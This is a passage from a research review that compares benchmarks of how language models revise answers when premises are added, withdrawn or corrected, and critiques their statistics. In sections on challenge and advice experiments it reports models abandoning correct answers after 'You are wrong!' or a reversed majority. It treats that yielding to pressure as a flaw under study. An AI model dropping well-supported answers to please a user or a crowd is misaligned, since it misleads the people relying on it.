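These differences are unreliable because they come from so few episodes. Qwen3-4B went from 13 right answers to 9, and Phi-4-mini from 19 to 17. Dhanda built 100 episodes but ran only subsets of 30 and 20, because the available computer was slow. The subsets also contain different episodes, so Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B had equal inertia on different problems. This weakens Dhanda's argument that a larger model doesn't revise better.

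The published rates don't quite match the formulas either. Phi-4-mini's first answer was right in 19 episodes, and no split of 19 episodes into two groups gives rates of exactly 0.200 and 0.100. Two repeated answers in ten answer-changing episodes and one needless change in ten answer-preserving episodes would give these rates, if episodes with a wrong first answer also count. As worded in Dhanda's appendix, the definitions include those episodes. Some of the inertia in the table may therefore come from models repeating an answer that was wrong from the start.

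Qwen3-0.6B shows why the abstention rate is needed. It answered "uncertain" after every edit, regardless of the premises, so it never over-revised. It was right in every episode that removed support, because "uncertain" is the correct answer there. It was also the only model whose accuracy rose after the edit, from 9 right answers to 12. It would rank as the best reviser of the four models if judged only by over-revision and the change in accuracy.

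The scoring method may have encouraged this habit. The software compared how probable each of the three labels was as the next word, averaging over tokens, and the models wrote no reasoning. Tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text. If a model splits "uncertain" into two tokens, the second is easy to predict from the first, which raises the average for that label.

### Why adding support was easier than removing it

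Qwen3-1.7B was right in every episode that added support and wrong in every episode that removed support or added a defeating fact. According to Dhanda, this is because a new supporting premise points directly to the new answer, whereas the other two edits require the model to recognise that an earlier justification has gone or no longer holds. The same distinction exists in the theory of belief change. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of that theory, uses the term "expansion" for adding beliefs without removing any. Adding support requires only expansion, while the other two edits require the model to give up a conclusion.

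Removing a premise adds a further difficulty because the model has to notice that something is missing. The edited list contains no statement that the support is gone, and the original list and the model's first answer still appear earlier in the conversation.

The results also allow a simpler explanation. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B never answered "uncertain" after an edit, so they were bound to fail every episode that removed support, however well they understood the change. Qwen3-1.7B was right whenever support was added and wrong whenever it was removed or defeated, as a model that answered "true" after every edit would be. Dhanda reports how often each model answered "uncertain" but not how often it answered "true". Phi-4-mini, which did use "uncertain", was right in 0.667 of the removal episodes, but the subset is so small that this could mean two out of three. Removing support always makes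 the answer uncertain in DeltaLogic, so the benchmark can't test whether a model keeps a conclusion that a second reason still supports, which Park and colleagues do test.

Larger models also have trouble with evidence that defeats a conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations that begin with general rules about invented things, so models cannot rely on facts from training. New information then arrives one piece at a time, and after each piece the model states whether a hypothesis follows. After GPT-5.1 answered "yes" in problems with rules that hold unless an exception arises, its next answer was right about 97 per cent of the time if the next piece supported the hypothesis and 3.5 per cent of the time if that piece defeated it.

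Sadhu and colleagues call this gap confirmation bias, but it measures inertia and doesn't require any preference for agreeable evidence. A model that has just answered "yes" and repeats itself will be right after supporting evidence and wrong after defeating evidence. The gap also varied greatly between tasks and models. GPT-5.1's gap shrank from 94 points to 25 in problems about categories that inherit properties from broader categories. On the problems with exceptions, Gemma-4-12B had a gap of 8 points, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 55.

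Reasoning before answering helped some models. On the problems with exceptions, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points when it answered directly and 1 point when it could write out its reasoning first. The small models in DeltaLogic had to answer directly, so their results may be a poor guide to how they would perform if they could reason first. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 67 points.

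For the same problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each piece of information strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the defeating pieces as weakening, but gave the right answer about the hypothesis on only 20.3 per cent of those turns. The model seems able to monitor how new information affects a hypothesis without using that assessment to control its answer.

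Two other results cast doubt on that reading. When the question about the effect came before the one about the hypothesis, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating evidence fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent, and three other models' accuracy also dropped sharply. If the models reliably recognised what the evidence did, their answers should not depend so heavily on the order of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B also labelled as "weakening" 83.9 per cent of negative-sounding pieces of evidence that changed nothing because earlier evidence had already defeated the hypothesis. Some correct labels may therefore be reactions to negative wording.

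### Evidence that comes in degrees

Labels such as "true" and "uncertain" hide partial revisions. A model whose confidence falls from 95 to 60 per cent has changed its belief considerably but may still answer "true". In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities instead. They built their test from published data on how drugs affect gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

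Each problem states a hypothesis tested in a real experiment but hides the result. For example, one hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in SNU-1, a line of cancer cells. The model may receive results showing that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cells and raised it in a line of skin cells. It then estimates the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. The hidden results support half of the hypotheses in the test.

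To study revision, Igoe and colleagues took 256 problems from each of the three areas and asked for an estimate with no evidence, then with one finding, then with two, and so on up to sixteen. All models saw the findings in the same order. The size of an update is the change in the odds, where odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

update = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

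The unit for updates is the deciban. A model that moves from 50 to 67 per cent doubles its odds, an update of about 3 decibans. Because the unit is logarithmic, two updates of 3 decibans in the same direction add up to 6.

On average, every model raised its probability estimate after supporting findings, lowered it after refuting ones, and changed it only slightly after inconclusive ones. The size of the changes differed widely. After sixteen findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, while the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had moved 4.37. A model that started at 50 per cent would end at about 58 per cent with the first change and 73 per cent with the second.

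Igoe and colleagues also checked whether each model's updates were the right size, given the hidden results. They measured this with a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning had the lowest slope, 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a version of the same model that they had trained to give accurate probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between. Claude Opus 5 could overreact to single findings and still end up close to where it started, because updates in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers note that random variation in a model's stated probabilities also lowers the slope, so the true overreaction is probably somewhat milder.

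Two differences between the tests could explain why these models overreact while those in DeltaLogic and DeReLab stick to their answers. Igoe and colleagues only add findings and never retract one. They also ask for each estimate in a new request that includes the findings so far but none of the model's earlier estimates, so the model has no previous answer to stick to. An average in the right direction is also an easier standard to meet than a correct label in each case, because it can hide many individual updates in the wrong direction.

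Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, separated the effect of new evidence from that of an earlier answer. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient in intensive care would need a ventilator within a day. In one experiment they kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. Mild, moderate and strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and matching signs of improvement lowered it by 12, 19 and 26. For every kind of change, at least 87 per cent of updates went in the right direction. Irrelevant additions did not change the estimate.

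In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's measurements fixed and changed the earlier estimate. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some reliance on an earlier assessment is reasonable, because the assessor may have known something that the current measurements don't show. But when Zeng and Zhang gave the model its own earlier estimates, its later predictions became less accurate in 46 per cent of cases and more accurate in 30 per cent. The same model can thus respond strongly to new evidence and still rely too much on its earlier answers. A test based on fresh requests would not detect this reliance.

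### Is the smallest change the right one?

In DeltaLogic, a model should change only the conclusions that an edit affects, in keeping with the AGM principle of giving up as little as possible. *AGM-Bench* tests seven models directly on the AGM rules, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often broke the rules that require minimal change and leave unrelated beliefs alone. Over a series of revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini, revised better in a single step but deteriorated faster over several.

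People don't follow the principle closely either. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 60 participants each. In one scenario, worried people find it difficult to concentrate, but Alice was worried and concentrated without difficulty. Participants could restore consistency by rejecting either the general rule or the claim that Alice was worried.

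In the first experiment, participants explained the conflict in their own words, and in 83.4 per cent of the classifiable explanations they rejected or altered a rule. In the second, the researchers gave participants an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, for example that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite worry. 85.5 per cent of revisions were then non-minimal, usually because the participant changed a rule.

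Whether these revisions are larger than necessary depends on how we measure size. Vasileiou and colleagues count a change to a rule as non-minimal because a general rule carries more information than a single fact. They acknowledge that a standard version of the theory treats rejecting the rule and rejecting the fact as equally acceptable. Many participants may also have changed the rule only slightly, for example to say that worried people *usually* find it hard to concentrate.

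The third experiment replaced each general rule with several specific ones and used a stricter measure, which counted a revision as non-minimal only if it changed more statements than consistency required. The share of non-minimal revisions fell to 67.2 per cent, still a clear majority. In the simplest scenarios one change was enough, but participants made 2.14 on average.

Even these extra changes can be sensible. In one of the simple scenarios, orange juice and cola both contain sugar and should both give Tom energy, but the orange juice doesn't. The explanation is that sugary drinks may not give energy to people with metabolic disorders. Anyone who concludes that Tom has such a disorder should also doubt that cola gives him energy. Consistency requires only the change about orange juice, but the change about cola follows from the explanation. It would be excessive only for someone who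 had learned nothing except that the juice didn't give Tom energy.

These studies describe what people do, which doesn't settle what a model should do. Vasileiou and colleagues argue that an AI system needs to anticipate such revisions to keep track of what its users believe. The right standard for judging a model's own answers depends on the test. DeltaLogic specifies which premise has changed, so the model never has to choose what to give up, and a conclusion that has lost its only support is unjustified under any theory of revision. On the scientific findings, a model should match its updates to the strength of the evidence, so one that always made the smallest possible update would do badly.

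Minimal change matters most when new information contradicts old beliefs and there are several ways to resolve the contradiction, as with the black swan. *From Doyle to AGM* says revision aims to keep the most reliable or important beliefs, which may mean giving up several weak ones to save a strong one. A benchmark that penalises a model for dropping an additional belief therefore needs to show that the new information gave no reason to doubt that belief.

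## Withdrawing one reason when another remains

Many conclusions rest on more than one reason and can still hold when one is withdrawn. Park and colleagues built their study around this possibility. In their simplest task, a model picks one of three candidates under a fixed rule. The right choice is the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. The answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement "B has priority". B is still the right answer, but now because of its score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the same withdrawal would have changed the answer to A.

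### The evidence before and after

Let E₀ be the facts and rules that the model receives at the start, and let R be the items that the user withdraws. The remaining evidence is everything in E₀ except R:

E₁ = E₀ \ R

A case is answer-preserving when E₀ and E₁ support the same answer, and answer-changing when they don't.

The model answers the question, reads an instruction such as "Withdraw 'B has priority'", and answers the same question again. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in the conversation, so the model has to ignore the withdrawn item while still using the rest.

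Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used the candidate task, which they call SimplePriority, and problems from FOLIO, ProofWriter and bAbI, a collection of short reports about people moving between places. In each dataset, half of the cases preserve the answer and half change it.

| Dataset | Question | Withdrawal that preserves the answer | Withdrawal that changes it |
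|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | Which candidate? | B's priority, when B has the highest score | B's priority, when another candidate has the highest score |
| bAbI | Where is Mary? | An earlier report about Mary, or a report about someone else | The latest report about Mary |
| FOLIO | Is the conclusion true, false or unknown? | A premise the answer can do without | A premise the answer needs |
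| ProofWriter | Is the statement true, false or unknown? | Three facts or rules, leaving at least one proof intact | Three facts or rules that break every proof |

### How often the models were right

The table below gives mean accuracy in per cent. In the "direct" columns the model replied with the answer alone, and in the "reasoned" columns it wrote a brief reason first.

| Dataset | First answer | Should stand, direct | Should change, direct | Should stand, reasoned | Should change, reasoned |
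|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

SimplePriority gives the clearest evidence of over-revision, because the models' first answers were almost always right. When the answer should have stayed the same, they changed it more than half the time. The high score on answer-changing cases does not by itself show that the models revise correctly, because a model that always dropped B and took the better of the other two candidates would get every answer-changing case right and every answer-preserving case wrong. OLMo-3-7B came close to this pattern, scoring 98.9 per cent on answer-changing cases and 0.2 per cent on answer-preserving ones.

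The average also hides large differences between models. Qwen3-14B kept 17.1 per cent of the answers that should not have changed, Llama-3.1-8B 91.1 per cent and Qwen3-32B 97.8 per cent. Writing a reason first raised Qwen3-14B to 97.5 per cent but left Mistral-7B at 9.0. It raised Gemma-3-4B from 61.7 to 97.5 per cent on these cases but lowered it from 55.8 to 43.2 on cases where the answer should have changed, so writing a reason seems mainly to have made that model keep B more often.

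Some of the written reasons show where the mistake occurred. In one case, candidate S had priority and scored 837, X scored 774 and U scored 701. After the user withdrew S's priority, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B both wrote that they should now choose the highest score, but named X with 774. They had the right rule but left S out of the comparison, as if the user had withdrawn S itself.

On FOLIO, the models were right more often after an answer-changing withdrawal (81.3 per cent) than before any withdrawal (63.1 per cent). This is probably because the right answer after such a withdrawal is always "unknown", and many models reply "unknown" whenever a premise is withdrawn. Gemma-3-4B, for example, got 89.8 per cent of the answer-changing cases right and 7.2 per cent of the answer-preserving ones.

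The pattern reverses on bAbI, where models answering directly did better when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. Four of the ten models produced this reversal (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B). On bAbI, the right answer after a change is always another known place, so a model that gives up the old answer must also find the new one to be correct. For example, if reports put Mary first in the kitchen and then in the garden, and the user withdraws the second report, the model has to answer that Mary is in the kitchen.

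Five of the ten models also show the reversal on ProofWriter, although the average does not. Low accuracy on ProofWriter cases where the answer changes does not necessarily mean that a model kept its old answer. In one example, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both dropped the old answer and wrote that nothing remaining supported the statement. They then treated this lack of support as disproof and answered "false" instead of the correct "unknown".

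### Whether a second reason really remained

In many of the answer-preserving cases, the withdrawn item was never a reason for the answer. For example, a report about John has no bearing on where Mary is. In Park and colleagues' example for FOLIO, the premises are that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat and Anna is a teacher. The user withdraws the premise about Anna, which gives no reason to doubt that Milo is an animal. If cases like this are common in the FOLIO set, the 30.9 per cent is even worse than it appears, though the figure also includes problems that the models got wrong from the start. The FOLIO test set is also narrow, because its 500 pairs of cases come from 24 original problems, varied by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

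SimplePriority removes a real reason, but the score begins to matter only once nobody has priority. The clearest case of a conclusion with a second reason is a ProofWriter problem with two proofs. One such problem states that the bald eagle is blue, that it is big, and that if it is big, it is blue. After the user withdrew the first statement and two unrelated rules, the other two statements still proved that the eagle was blue. Park and colleagues selected this problem because so many models got it wrong, and they show the written answers of five models. None of the five answered "true", and Llama-3.1-8B answered "false" even though it found the surviving rule. The averages combine ProofWriter problems with one, two or three minimal proofs, so they don't measure how often models overlook a second proof.

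### Reported need to look at the evidence again

A model that has to revise an answer may need to consult the evidence again, so it also needs to recognise when it is missing information. Park and colleagues therefore asked the models, after the withdrawal, whether what they retained from their first assessment was enough or whether they needed to revisit the original evidence. The researchers worded the question in three ways to check that the results did not depend on the phrasing.

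When nothing was withdrawn, the models reported needing to revisit the evidence at most 4 per cent of the time on average. A withdrawal raised this rate under every wording. The rate was lower when the answer should stand than when it should change on bAbI, FOLIO and ProofWriter, but similar in both cases on SimplePriority.

The exception suggests that the models may have been judging whether the withdrawn statement was relevant to the question, rather than whether their answer still held. In SimplePriority, the user withdraws the same statement in both kinds of case, and only the scores differ. In the other datasets, the user withdraws different items, and those in the answer-preserving cases often have nothing to do with the question. A model could report less need to look again just because the withdrawn sentence is about Anna and the question is about Milo. That judgement would be useful,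 but the model could make it without tracking what its first answer depended on.

The equal rates on SimplePriority may be sensible, because a first answer of "B" doesn't record who had the highest score, so a model has to compare the scores in either case. Whatever the reports reflect, they did not control the answers well. On FOLIO, the models reported less need to revisit the evidence when their answer should stand, and then got most of those cases wrong. The evidence stayed in the conversation, so reporting a need for it had no consequences, unlike making a query that uses up a turn.

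### Blocking access to parts of the conversation

Park and colleagues also looked inside the network for the source of the second answer. In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on what the network computed at earlier positions. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position of the input. In nine of the models, the researchers stopped that position from drawing directly on the original evidence, the model's first answer, or both, and measured the effect.

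On answer-preserving SimplePriority cases, accuracy was 51.3 per cent with full access. Blocking access to the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points, while blocking access to the first answer raised it by 0.9. On FOLIO, no block changed average accuracy by more than 1.4 points. On bAbI, blocking either source alone lowered answer-preserving accuracy by 7 to 9 points, but blocking both lowered it by 39.3, so the models may have been able to use either source when the other was missing.

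The block closes only one route by which the model can use the evidence. Positions between the evidence and the end of the input, such as those of the repeated question, have already drawn on the evidence, and the last position can get the information from them. The words that the model generates after the first one also have full access to the evidence. A small effect is therefore compatible with heavy use of the evidence, so it doesn't follow that the models reconsidered the evidence on SimplePriority and ignored it on FOLIO.

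A large effect is also ambiguous, since a model could use the scores without comparing all three. The averages also combine opposite effects in different models. Without direct access to its first answer, Qwen3-4B preserved 22.2 points more of its SimplePriority answers, while Gemma-3-4B preserved 17.9 points fewer. Park and colleagues treat the comparison between runs with and without blocks as descriptive because the runs used different software and separately generated first answers.

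### Instructions and training

One remedy is to tell the model what a withdrawal means. Park and colleagues tested thirteen instructions on five of the models, inserting them between the withdrawal and the repeated question. The most successful type directed the model to the remaining evidence; one version ended "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When models answered directly, this type raised accuracy on answer-preserving cases by an average of 3.2 points across the four datasets. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on SimplePriority but fell by 0.8 points on FOLIO.

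Much of this small improvement may not come from the content of the instruction. General advice to be careful and accurate, with no mention of the withdrawal, raised SimplePriority accuracy by 7.0 points and the overall average by 1.4. The researchers also generated the first answers separately for the runs without instructions, which could account for differences of a point or two.

Training had a much larger effect. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the same five models on several hundred examples of withdrawals with the right final answers, then tested each model on new cases.

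| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset: should stand | Trained on the same dataset: should change | Trained on SimplePriority: should stand | Trained on SimplePriority: should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

The figures are mean changes in percentage points. When training and test cases came from the same dataset, accuracy rose on both kinds of case. The models had learned, at least for that type of problem, to distinguish withdrawals that should change the answer from those that shouldn't. If they had only become less likely to change their answers, accuracy would not have risen on both kinds.

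Training on SimplePriority helped much less elsewhere. On FOLIO, the average gain of 6.0 points comes largely from Gemma-3-4B, which improved by 23.4 points on answer-preserving cases but lost 12.4 on answer-changing ones. The other four models gained less than 2 points on average. Gemma-3-4B seems to have shifted towards keeping answers in general, which the training might cause without improving the model's understanding of withdrawals.

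The design of SimplePriority may explain the weak transfer. In every training example, no candidate has priority at the end, so the correct final answer is always the candidate with the highest score. A model can therefore reach nearly perfect accuracy by learning to pick the highest score, without checking whether a conclusion still has support. A better training set would include some examples that withdraw a score or another candidate's claim but leave B's priority in place.

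Park and colleagues also trained models on the four datasets in sequence. Performance improved on all four, but the models forgot some of what they had learned from earlier datasets unless training kept repeating those examples. Models can therefore learn several types of withdrawal, but this doesn't establish that they have learned a general procedure.

### Why the models in DeltaLogic seemed inert

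DeltaLogic appeared to show the opposite fault, inertia. Part of the conflict disappears when we compare the same model on the same material. Qwen3-4B failed every episode in which Dhanda removed support. Those episodes were all built from ProofWriter, and on Park and colleagues' ProofWriter cases the model was right only 15.4 per cent of the time when the answer should change. On their FOLIO cases it was right 91.0 per cent of the time when the answer should change and 35.6 per cent when it should stand. So even within one study, the same model can seem inert on one dataset and prone to over-revision on another.

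The form of the change probably also matters. Park and colleagues quote the lost premise and tell the model to withdraw it, whereas DeltaLogic just removes it from the list. DeltaLogic also had no cases where a model could needlessly abandon an answer after a withdrawal, so its low over-revision rates don't show whether models would do so.

An experiment on advice shows that one model can readily switch between the two faults. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-3-12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which they had invented so that they could set both. In some runs Gemma could see its first answer, and in others they replaced that answer with "xx".

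Gemma never changed its answer when its first answer was visible and the other model's answer was hidden. When the other model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39.2 per cent of cases if its first answer was visible and in 85.0 per cent if it was hidden.

Changing is sometimes right, because advice is evidence. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and a is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the confidence it should have afterwards:

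p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model should lower its confidence to 63 per cent and keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, a fall that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37 per cent, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the first answer changed Gemma's confidence by almost the right amount.

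Gemma therefore kept a visible answer when nothing contradicted it, and overreacted to opposition. DeltaLogic's revised premise lists contain no explicit objection to the first answer. But a person might take an instruction to withdraw the premise behind that answer as an objection, and the instruction might affect a model similarly.

### Whether a withdrawal acts as a hint

In ordinary conversation, people rarely withdraw a premise for no reason, so a model trained on human text may treat a withdrawal as a sign that its answer was wrong. Experiments that challenge an answer without changing any evidence can show how much such a sign would affect the model's answer.

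In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations. The table shows how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
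|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after a mild question and fewer than a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7 per cent after the question and 71 per cent after the contradiction. A general lack of confidence can't explain both results, because both models should then have lost more right answers after the stronger challenge. They seem to have reacted to particular phrases. Whether a model changes its answer can also depend on the subject. *Who Flips?* (2026), which tested models with plausible arguments for wrong answers, found more changes in moral disputes, security studies and professional law than in mathematics.

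The counts are more informative than the benchmark's own score, which gives two points for a question answered correctly both times and one for a question answered correctly once. This is equivalent to averaging accuracy before and after the challenge, so a model that changes ten right answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to right ones gets the same score as if it had changed none.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating for each right answer, subtracted it for each wrong one and divided the total by 200. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0, the highest of the four, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy would score exactly 69.0 if it always gave a rating of 100. The other three models scored between 8 and 18 points more than they would have by always giving 100. Gemini was steady under challenge,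 but this score doesn't show that its confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Being asked again could also make a model change its answer, and *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated this from the effect of a challenge. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if sure it was wrong, it lost 5 of those correct answers. It lost 12 after a bare "Again, briefly". After "I think that's wrong", with no alternative answer, it lost 71 and corrected only 12 of its 81 errors. For this small model, the suggestion of an error caused most of the losses, and it made right answers wrong far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

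A request for self-criticism can have a similar effect without any claim that the answer is wrong. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 models 130 difficult cases in fields such as medical diagnosis and code review. Each model first analysed a case alone and stated its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its own analysis in private. Finally, it received the views of eight other AI systems and a summary of the consensus, and revised again. Separating the last two steps helps distinguish changes made through self-review from changes made under social pressure.

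In a check, five models revised 37 per cent of their claims when given a general request to review the analysis. They revised 96 per cent when asked for their least certain claim, the best argument against their most certain one and any contradictions. Neither request gave them new evidence. We can't call these revisions mistakes, because 100 of the 130 cases have no single right answer, but the large difference shows how much revision depends on the wording of the request.

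The last step contained two kinds of information: the other systems' arguments and the number of systems on each side. Abtahi and colleagues reversed the reported consensus for 11 models but left the arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.2 points, while those of Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 3.1 rose by 7.3 and 11.6 points. The researchers take these rises as evidence that Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 3.1 normally follow the majority. Models that cited the majority to justify their revisions in the ordinary test also tended to react more strongly to the reversal.

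The study's main conclusion, on metacognition, is that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own. The published scores don't support this well. From GPT-4.1 Nano through GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, evaluation rose from 46.3 to 67.5 and control from 62.1 to 82.3, so control improved about as much as evaluation. In the Gemma models, the two scores rise and fall together. Other language models judged both abilities from the same written answers, and a single factor accounts for 80 per cent of the variation between models, so the scores may largely reflect how well a model explains itself.

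The challenge experiments make it plausible that models treat a withdrawal as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Their tendency to give up FOLIO answers after losing an unrelated premise fits this explanation. The bAbI results fit less well, because the hint should be just as strong there, yet the models kept their answers more often than they correctly changed them. If withdrawals do act as hints, instructions not to assume that the first answer was right or wrong should also have helped more. They raised answer-preserving accuracy by 9.4 points on SimplePriority but by only 1.8 on average.

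The written reasons about candidate S suggest a different mistake, in which the model misreads the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the removal of the candidate. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer on SimplePriority, but a small change to the task could separate them. Half of its examples already include a list of three irrelevant numbers, and the user could withdraw one of those instead of B's priority. A model that still abandoned B would be reacting to the act of withdrawal, whereas one that abandoned B only when its priority was withdrawn would be misreading what the user had withdrawn.

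## Keeping track of which hypotheses remain possible

The withdrawal tests record one answer at a time, so they don't show which other answers a model still thinks possible. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a model receives evidence turn by turn and must list every hypothesis still consistent with all the evidence so far. The hypotheses come from a fixed list that the model sees at the start.

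### Rules and circuits

One of BeliefTrack's two tasks is rule discovery, in which a host has a secret rule about triples of numbers. Each turn, the host presents a triple and says whether it obeys the rule. Xu and colleagues adapted the task from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, whose participants tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6.

One prompt lists ten candidate rules, including that the numbers are in ascending order, that their sum is above 10, and that their range (the largest minus the smallest) is at most 5.

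| Evidence | Ascending order | Sum above 10 | Range at most 5 | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6): yes | Fits | Fits | Fits | All three |
| (3, 8, 1): no | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Ascending order, range |
| Correction: (3, 8, 1) is "yes" | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Sum |

A rule remains possible after a "no" if it also predicts "no" for that triple. The numbers 3, 8 and 1 don't ascend, and their range is 7, so the ascending and range rules both predict "no" and remain possible. The numbers sum to 12, so the sum rule predicts "yes" and is ruled out. When the host corrects the label to "yes", the sum rule becomes possible again and the other two are ruled out.

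A player who remembers only the current list of possible rules can't handle this correction. As long as evidence is only added, the list can only shrink, so the player can check each new triple against the remaining rules and forget the others. After the correction, checking only the remaining rules leaves none, because neither of them accepts (3, 8, 1). The player must go back to all three rules and check them against both triples.

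In circuit diagnosis, the hypotheses are faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence is instrument readings. One circuit has a battery, a switch and four resistors, with eleven possible faults. The prompt lists the readings each fault would produce. In a published example, the first reading shows no current through resistor R4, which leaves four possible faults: a dead battery, a switch stuck open, a break in R4, or a break in R3, which is on the same branch. The second reading shows no voltage across R4. This rules out a break in R4, because a broken resistor on a live branch has a voltage across the gap. The host then replaces the second reading with one that does show a voltage across R4, leaving a break in R4 as the only possible fault.

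Every hypothesis predicts a definite result for every triple or reading, so a program can work out the correct list at each turn by checking each hypothesis against the evidence currently in force. Scoring therefore doesn't require a human or another model to judge the answers, and the model being tested needs no outside facts.

### Failing to stay and failing to update

Xu and colleagues measure three kinds of error: failing to stay, failing to update, and getting a correct list wrong after irrelevant remarks. In the stay test, the evidence first narrows the list and then becomes redundant. For example, if the host labelled (9, 2, 1) "no" before correcting anything, the ascending and range rules would both remain possible, so the list should not change. A wrong list here is a failed stay. In the update test, the host corrects an earlier item in a way that changes the right list, and a wrong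 list on that turn is a failed update.

These measures cover more than over-revision and inertia. A model that drops its old list after a correction but gets the new one wrong has failed to update, even though it showed no inertia. The definitions also seem to count a list that was wrong from the start. The list must match exactly, so one missing or extra hypothesis is enough for a failure.

In rule discovery, Qwen3.5-9B failed 47.0 per cent of stay cases and 60.0 per cent of update cases. In circuit diagnosis, it failed 43.2 and 62.7 per cent respectively. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, failed 98 or 99 per cent of both kinds of case in both tasks. Xu and colleagues report these rates only for the two small models, but three larger ones, including GPT-5.2, also made many errors in a pilot that added irrelevant remarks.

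The rates look worse than a user's typical experience would be, because the researchers ran each case three times and counted it as failed if any run failed. If every run had the same independent chance q of failing, the reported rate would be

1 − (1 − q)³

A rate of 47.0 per cent would then mean that about 19 per cent of single runs failed, and a rate of 60.0 per cent would mean that about 26 per cent did. The true figures are probably higher because cases differ in difficulty. For the 47.0 per cent rate, the share of single runs that failed must lie between 15.7 per cent, if each failed case failed only once, and 47.0 per cent, if each failed all three times.

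Corrections seem harder for Qwen3.5-9B than redundant evidence. In both tasks, it fails the update test more often than the stay test, even though a run in the stay test can go wrong on more than one turn and the update test scores only the correction.

Some failures are errors in applying a hypothesis to evidence and have little to do with keeping or changing a belief. In one published transcript, the only remaining rule required the middle number to be either the highest or the lowest of the three. The host labelled (9, −3, −6) "no". The model correctly worked out that this triple breaks the rule, but then crossed the rule off even though the "no" was consistent with it, which left its list empty. In the circuit example above, the model misread the prompt as saying that a break in R4 would produce no voltage across R4, and answered that R3 was broken. Xu and colleagues present the first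 transcript as drift in the model's beliefs and the second as a gap between its reasoning and its answer, but both also contain a plain error of this kind.

### Why a late correction is harder

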